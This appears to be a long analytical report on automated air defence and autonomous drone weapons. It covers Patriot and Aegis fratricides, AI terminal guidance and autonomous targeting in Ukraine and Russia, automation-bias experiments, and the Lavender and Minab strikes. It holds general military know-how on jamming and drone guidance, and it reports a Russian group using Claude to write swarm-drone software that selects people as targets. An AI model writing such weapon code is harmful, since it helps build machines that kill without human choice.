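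The director thought he was only ordering the batteries to get ready. They already had standing permission to fire at ballistic missiles, and all they still lacked was a ready launcher. His order met that condition, so it had the same effect as an order to fire.

According to the official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident. The command post then ordered two missiles launched. Hawley says instead that radar interference had created a false track, and that when the interceptor switched on its seeker and found no missile, it locked on to the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

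CNA supports Hawley's account of how the missile came to be fired and Central Command's account of what the radar had detected. The accounts of the order are fairly easy to reconcile, since bringing a launcher to ready amounted to firing it. It remains unclear whether the system misidentified a jet or showed a target that did not exist. Either way, agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

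The investigators also disagreed about blame. CNA notes that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order or been watching the information that identified the jets as friendly. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

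The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This was stricter than "weapons hold", which lets a crew defend itself. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat, though no more ballistic missiles came.

### A very low error rate that was still too high

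Patriot did well against the missiles it was meant to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

The board named three shortfalls behind the accidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles.

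These errors were rare per flight but made up a large share of engagements. Two wrongly attacked aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units fired on only eleven targets, so friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of them. If Iraq had launched 900 such missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. A classifier that is good enough for a mass attack can therefore be too unreliable when most aircraft in the sky are friendly, and a crew can't tell from the icon whether its classification is reliable.

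*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem to the Army before the war. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and the test results were never incorporated into training. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. The general who commissioned Hawley's study asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

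A 2003 Army briefing concluded that crews should run the Patriot system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also asked for more operator oversight and control. But an operator who sees the same icon and has the same minute to decide may do no better than the computer unless the Army also improves crews' information and training.

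### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, a crew had made a worse mistake in a case where humans alone made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The captain ordered the crew to launch two missiles.

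The Pentagon at first repeated the crew's errors in public. Its senior officer, Admiral William Crowe, said that the Iranian Airbus had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside the air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation, which concluded that the aircraft had been climbing at 10,000 feet, at 400 to 475 miles an hour and inside the corridor.

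Aegis measured the airliner's flight path correctly and the crew got it wrong, so people who favour automatic fire can fairly cite this case. But Aegis had not established that the aircraft was civilian, and it might still have shot the airliner down if it had been firing automatically. The result would have depended on the conditions the officers had entered. A rule limited to objects with the speed and height of a sea-skimming missile would have excluded the airliner, but a rule covering any unidentified aircraft that came too close might not have.

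### Did the usual limits prevent these errors?

Automatic air defence has met much less opposition than other autonomous weapons, and United States policy exempts many such systems from senior review. The main reasons are that these systems attack limited kinds of targets, operate in limited locations and work under human supervision. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) adds that crews usually turn on the automatic modes for short periods.

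These limits fit Phalanx on the open sea very well. They fitted Patriot in 2003 much less well:

- **Objects as targets.** Patriot was looking for missiles, which carry nobody. That gave no protection to the crews of aircraft that the computer took for missiles.
- **A small area.** Patriot reaches far beyond the ground it defends, and coalition aircraft were crossing its airspace all the time.
- **A short time.** The batteries stood watch for weeks, so the automatic mode was available long before any particular threat appeared.
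- **A crew watching.** Both times a crew was on duty, and both times it failed to prevent the attack.

The ICRC also says that a supervisor who is to step in needs an understanding of the situation, enough time, and a working means of intervening. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire and had about a minute to do so, but they lacked a wider picture of the sky. The tactical director could have left his launchers on standby, but he did not realise what the order to ready them would do. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

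The limits probably reduced the harm, because a battery attacks only what flies within its range and commanders could change the rules for every unit after an accident. But CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) warns that identical machines can share the same flaw, so the total danger depends on how many are operating and how soon someone corrects them. Up to 62 Patriot units from the United States and its allies took part in the war. The first correction after the Tornado was shot down was the standby rule, but a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 while that rule was in force.

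### Drone swarms and the argument from speed

Many drones are slow, which changes the argument for automation. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 30 seconds to cross the last 1.5 kilometres to a ship, six times as long as an ordinary anti-ship missile. A person could often judge a single drone in that time, but if twenty arrive together, the operator has a second and a half for each. The pressure to automate then comes from the number of targets. Friendly aircraft launched to meet the attack also crowd the sky.

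In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute. One jet was hit, and its crew ejected. The shots followed a volley of Houthi drones and anti-ship missiles that came earlier than the ship's crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the Navy's investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Gettysburg is an Aegis ship, like Vincennes, and in both cases investigators mainly criticised the people in the command centre.

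On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Janes reported that all six crew members survived. US Central Command called the shootdown a mistake and said the cause was under investigation, so these early reports are not evidence that a battery fired automatically.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memorandum of 28 September 2026, told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone weapons as an operational risk. The measures she describes cover areas such as radio frequencies, software approvals and safety reviews, and do not change who may decide to fire. Faster reviews could get useful defences to bases sooner, but they could also leave less time to find and fix classification errors like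 those Patriot's testers saw before 2003.

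## Have drones killed people without a human choosing the target?

Drones have probably killed people without a human choosing the target, though the public evidence is weaker than many headlines suggest. Air-defence crews let machines fire on their own because they had too little time to respond to incoming missiles. Drone crews in Ukraine let drones finish attacks alone because the enemy keeps cutting their radio link. Most drones that finish an attack alone still strike a target a person chose, but in a handful of reported cases, software apparently chose it.

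### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the most common kind of small attack drone in Ukraine, steers by video from its camera. One radio signal brings him the video and another carries his commands to the drone. Jammers drown out these signals with a stronger transmission on the same frequencies. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research organisation that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Large ones with their own generators disrupt signals over a wide area, while portable ones protect a single valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres.

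The portable jammers cut off the pilot's control just as aiming matters most, because a drone flying at 25 metres a second is only ten seconds from a tank when it comes within 250 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, and a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time.

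Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, but the fibre can snag or break and its spool adds weight. A small computer that can fly the drone by itself over the last stretch has neither drawback.

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is software that flies the end of an attack after an operator has marked the target. CSIS describes how this works in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

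1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. He flies it towards the target area while a display shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. If the link gets too poor, he switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming.
3. He searches the video for a target, confirms by eye what it is, and locks on to it.
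4. The onboard computer follows that object in the camera image and steers towards it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards thinner armour.
5. If the link fails, the drone carries on and strikes.

A rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone.

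CSIS puts the success rate of FPV attacks at around 10 to 20 per cent without this kind of software and 70 to 80 per cent with it. A unit that used to need eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. These numbers come from interviews, not a controlled trial, and some of the people interviewed sell the software. The gain is also smaller for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without the software and come closer to doubling their success rate with it. A drone guided by the software usually hits the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weak.

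Still, pilots in heavily jammed areas have reason to want AI guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said his crew could not have hit it without the extra guidance.

The pilot chose a particular vehicle, so the machine did not select the target. The drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, however far it flies alone afterwards. When the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, but he has already chosen the target. Whether the drone should then continue is a separate design question.

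A drone can still lose its target after locking on to it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) described simulations in which AI models wrote software for this hand-over. Each drone started 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle, and a box marked the vehicle in the first video frame only. Software by the best model, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 per cent of launches and a moving one in 47 per cent. When the car's colour blended into the background, the rate fell to 8 per cent. No model coped consistently with camouflage, evasive driving or decoy vehicles. The test measured how well models write guidance code with a few practice flights, so it is weak evidence of how often the systems in Ukraine fail.

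A drone starts selecting its own targets when its software is designed to look for another tank whenever it loses the first one. If the tracker instead drifts from the tank on to a car beside it, the drone hits something nobody chose, but by accident.

### From marking a target to finding one

Several Ukrainian companies intend to build drones that choose their own targets. CSIS describes a kit called ZIR whose software recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and locks on to them from a kilometre away. Its maker is working on a version that could search a specified zone and attack what it finds there, without a communications link. Another company, The Fourth Law, wants pilots only to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

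In late 2025 Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, told the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a drone able to find and destroy targets by itself did not exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices". The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It had left out automatic firing because the software might not tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one, especially if both wore the same uniform.

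DevDroid's representative added that the company could enable the feature. The gun already has the camera, computer and recognition software, so the only difference is whether someone has to press the button before it fires. It is therefore hard to tell from a captured weapon, or from the damage it did, whether a person chose the target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported possible case was in Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones had attacked retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel mentioned "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, and said these weapons could attack without a data link to the operator.

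The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, or how it knew which mode the drones were in, but many newspapers concluded that a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons had "remotely engaged" the retreating troops, a phrase that describes remote control at least as well as autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, says that an operator must press a button before the Kargu can attack a target.

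If the drones did search for themselves, their operators had chosen an area and perhaps a class of target, such as vehicles in a convoy, and the software chose the individual vehicles. If an operator marked each target first, the software only steered the drone to it, which is called terminal guidance. Neither the panel nor anyone since has published evidence that would settle which happened.

### The test near Bakhmut

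On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a more specific claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy that in 2024 Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode". According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said the drones had no video feed or other link to their operators and would kill everything they found in the chosen area.

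Nobody could watch the test, so the unit learned the result only when human pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards. They found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Most accounts place the test near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it more precisely, around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town to the west.

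If Kokhanovskyy is right, this is an unusually clear case of a machine choosing its own target. People chose the area and the moment of launch, but not a particular truck or even trucks as a class. The software had to find two men and a vehicle and attack them, which is target selection under the Pentagon's definition. The instruction was even looser than "weapons free" because it made no exception for friendly forces.

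But almost all of this account depends on Kokhanovskyy, who is the source for the test, the mode the drones were in and what the later flights found. Kyiv has not confirmed any of it. Kokhanovskyy runs a drone company, so he could profit from a reputation for advanced technology. However, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The story is therefore awkward for his government and would be an odd one to invent in front of an embassy's guests.

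Even an honest witness could be wrong about the deaths, because the pilots who came later saw bodies and a truck in a place where artillery and other drones were also killing people. The pilots could not have seen whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender when the quadcopters arrived. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test.

### Russia's V2U

The Russian evidence is different because Ukraine has recovered the drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a propeller-driven drone with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the agency said the drone could search for and select targets using AI. Its computer was a Jetson Orin, a small module from the American company Nvidia. When satellite navigation failed,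 the drone could find its way by comparing the ground below with stored images.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian forces, described an attack by seven V2Us on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said the drones seemed to notice vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, then formed a circle and dived. Their coloured wings helped them recognise each other. If he read the attack correctly, people had chosen little more than the area and the types of object to attack, and the drones chose the market and the vehicles.

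Beskrestnov inferred this from how the drones flew. The V2Us that Ukraine examined at the time also contained a router and a Ukrainian SIM card, and a pilot could fly them by hand over the mobile phone network, so a person could have directed the attack. If the drones did choose their targets, Long War Journal writes, the software may have failed to recognise civilians, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them.

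*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) later strengthened the case for autonomy. It drew on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2Us that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone and kept using it despite civilian casualties. Russia may have removed the radio from later versions, which would reconcile her account with the earlier one, but we still wouldn't know whether a person chose the targets in Velykyi Burluk.

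### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six. The investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the drones but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of them was transmitting. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images it used to navigate, read its code and identify the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

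They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software would pick out something to hit, such as a propane tank. But according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall.

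The missing antennas are the strongest part of this evidence. A drone can receive commands without transmitting, so radio silence alone would prove less, but it can't receive them without an antenna. If the officials are right about the hardware, no one could have approved the final dive or called it off. The computer is weaker evidence, because a drone with ordinary terminal guidance also needs one. The code is more informative than the computer because it shows which classes of object the software could look for.

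Wreckage and code cannot show what the drone was doing in its last seconds. It may have locked on to a tank and hit a wall on the way, or it may still have been navigating and not yet started looking for a target. A recording of the camera images and the software's decisions might settle this, but none has been made public. The link between this evidence and the three deaths also depends on Ukrainian officials' account. They let reporters photograph the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

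In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He is right that nobody chose the three victims, but the software does not seem to have chosen them either. They died because a drone on its way to something else hit a building. A drone with no AI, flying to fixed coordinates, could have done the same. People made the decision that contributed most to the deaths, which was to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. It is harder to determine who is legally responsible for deaths like these.

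It is unclear whether the weapon was autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. If its operators meant it to attack only the propane tanks at one station, they had picked something close to a "specific target group", which might make the drone semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised along the way, it was autonomous. The published accounts fit the single-station case slightly better, but they do not cover what the drone would have done if it had passed another station.

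The case is therefore strong evidence that Russia launches drones that carry target-finding software and that nobody can control afterward, but much weaker evidence that a machine's choice killed someone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Given what Beskrestnov and Bondar had already reported about the V2U, it would be safer to call them the first documented deaths of this kind.

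### Russian developers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russia-based group that used the company's AI model Claude to build software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. The group began in mid-May 2026 and called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Claude wrote and tested code that let the drones share information, steer towards a target by camera and give the signal to detonate. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base.

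The group trained the recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and exempted Russian equipment. One target class was "person". Anthropic says the design let the onboard model select targets and order detonation with no human involved. If so, the developers would have chosen the target classes months in advance, whoever launched the drones would have chosen the area, and the software would have selected which people to kill.

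Anthropic could see the developers' requests and code, so its account is good evidence of what they were trying to build, but it did not observe any attack. The group ran simulations and loaded some of the software on to real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the group flew an armed drone. Anthropic thinks the developers were probably freelancers rather than a Russian state body. They claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. Anthropic banned their accounts.

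A small team using a commercial AI model could evidently get a long way towards building a weapon that selects people as targets. This makes reports that such weapons have been used in combat more believable in general, but it doesn't confirm any particular report.

### How common are these attacks?

By late 2026 terminal guidance was routine. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who said in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, or roughly 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and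 targeting.

The Hornet's tracking system can detect, follow and attack targets by itself, but the source did not say whether an operator chose each one first. Official descriptions of other drones are just as vague. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports a statement by Ukraine's defence ministry that the software on its long-range drones takes over on the final approach and identifies military equipment in the video. The software may be finding a radar that an officer has already picked from a satellite photograph, or it may be choosing its own target from whatever equipment is there.

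Attacks in which the machine selects the target seem to be much rarer. Meduza reported that both armies used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target, and were still experimenting with anything more autonomous. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing its own in occupied Crimea. No one has reported deaths from the drones there. In 2025 the founder of The Fourth Law told the BBC that Ukraine could have thousands of fully autonomous systems by the end of 2026, but no public count suggests that it has reached that number.

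The V2U may have chosen its own targets many times. In May 2025 Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 of them a day, or about 11,000 to 18,000 a year at that rate. If one in ten searched for its own target, machines would have selected targets more than a thousand times in a year. But no one outside the Russian forces knows the actual proportion, which could be close to zero or close to 100%.

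A better count will be hard to get. A drone without a radio link sends back no video, and it destroys its own computer when it explodes as intended. Most of what investigators know about the Russian software comes from drones that failed to explode or that Ukraine brought down. Even the army that launched the drones may not know whom they killed unless it sends another drone to look.

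## Does a human's approval make an attack safer?

Having a person approve each target a drone chooses probably makes attacks safer when the person can see something the machine can't and has time to look at it. Without those conditions, people in experiments often accept bad advice. Nobody has published measurements of how often that happens in combat.

Supporters of human approval expect the person approving an attack to catch the machine's errors. They say she may also know something its sensors can't detect, such as that a family has moved back into a house, and that she can decline an attack that is lawful but unwise. They also expect that her approval will make someone answerable for the result.

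Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong targets and a tenth of the right ones approves 50 wrong and 810 right, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 6. If better software gets only 10 of the 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer prevents 5 wrongful attacks but also blocks 99 attacks on right targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends, as with the choice between consent and a veto, on how serious the consequences of a missed attack would be.

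### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

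People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice.

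In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In a statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they had read that the adviser was thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

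Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better results, though they can't prove it. They also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. That figure is probably misleading, because they counted 516 trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. It therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time, received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer.

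A larger military experiment also found little sign of blind trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system. Its sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

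This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it measured how willing people were to approve a strike, not how well they could spot a bad one. An officer could reject the software's proposals more often than a colleague's and still miss the bad ones.

Other experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed civilian participants a rapid series of eight aerial images, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants decided whether to change their answer and whether to fire a missile.

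The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67 per cent in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

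Professional expertise doesn't fully protect people either. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly.

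People seem to rely on a machine more when they are unsure of themselves and when it has a good record, which helps reconcile these results. The West Point cadets could check the answer by looking at the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and those who gave way had been less confident to begin with. The radiologists had seen the system get ten cases right.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for armies, because they want targeting systems to be consistently accurate. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in a hundred cases has much less practice at catching errors and less reason to expect one.

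People defer to human advisers too. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. About 48 per cent changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the kind of adviser made almost no difference. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors, but they suggest that an officer would not think independently just because a recommendation came from a colleague instead of a machine.

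### Lavender

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality in war comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine reported that Lavender, a decision-support system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and potential targets. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

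According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the system had selected someone. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

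The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the Israeli military disputed this, saying the computer's data was only advisory and humans made the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and say that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

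If the 20-second account is accurate, an officer who confirmed only that a target was a man would notice if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though Israel did not attack everyone on it.

Twenty officers working eight hours a day could have reviewed the names more carefully, spending ten minutes on each, in about 39 days. If commanders chose not to require this, the main failure was their policy rather than automation bias in the officers who followed it, and better training for those officers would not fix it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that have soldiers trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves.

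### The school in Minab

Official findings on AI-assisted targeting are scarce. In 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research organisation CIGI, calls him the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting.

The most important recent case is the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 123 of the dead were children. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published it by late October, so its known findings come from officials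 who spoke to Bloomberg.

Those officials said investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) reports all four factors, but the article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI.

A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), reports that the military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

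Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes the software, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. The staff seem to have thought Maven was doing a check that Palantir had never promised. Psychologists call this an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because a machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors because its participants only responded to advice.

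A person probably approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though the inquiry is unpublished and AI's role remains unresolved. Eleven days after the strike, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That rule would not have protected the school if the person who approved the attack saw the same old database entry, but checking a recent photograph might have.

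*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), which quotes Cooper's statement, also reports that a 20-person team with Maven matched work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The smaller team is far more efficient, but it also has far fewer people who might notice a football pitch.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI can make sense even as a response to overreliance on AI, because software can easily find every target whose last photograph is eight years old. But the software would have found the analyst's note only if someone had connected it to the system where the note was stored.

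### People also shoot the wrong targets

None of this shows that people would do better alone. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct radar data, and unaided participants in Holbrook's experiments got roughly three in ten identifications wrong. Holbrook and colleagues accept that AI recommendations could save lives where the AI is more accurate than people. A machine also does not get tired or fire early out of fear.

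In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes such a mistake from his own experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

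Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could mistake for a target. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that a soldier can judge this from context while a machine only compares patterns.

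He may be right about the street, but his own story doesn't show it. A human judged the situation in 2009, with excellent soldiers and several sources of information, and got it wrong. He had no source that could contradict the others. His snipers and machine-gunners were looking at the same ridge and expecting the same enemy, much as two Patriot batteries with the same radar confirmed each other's mistake in 2003.

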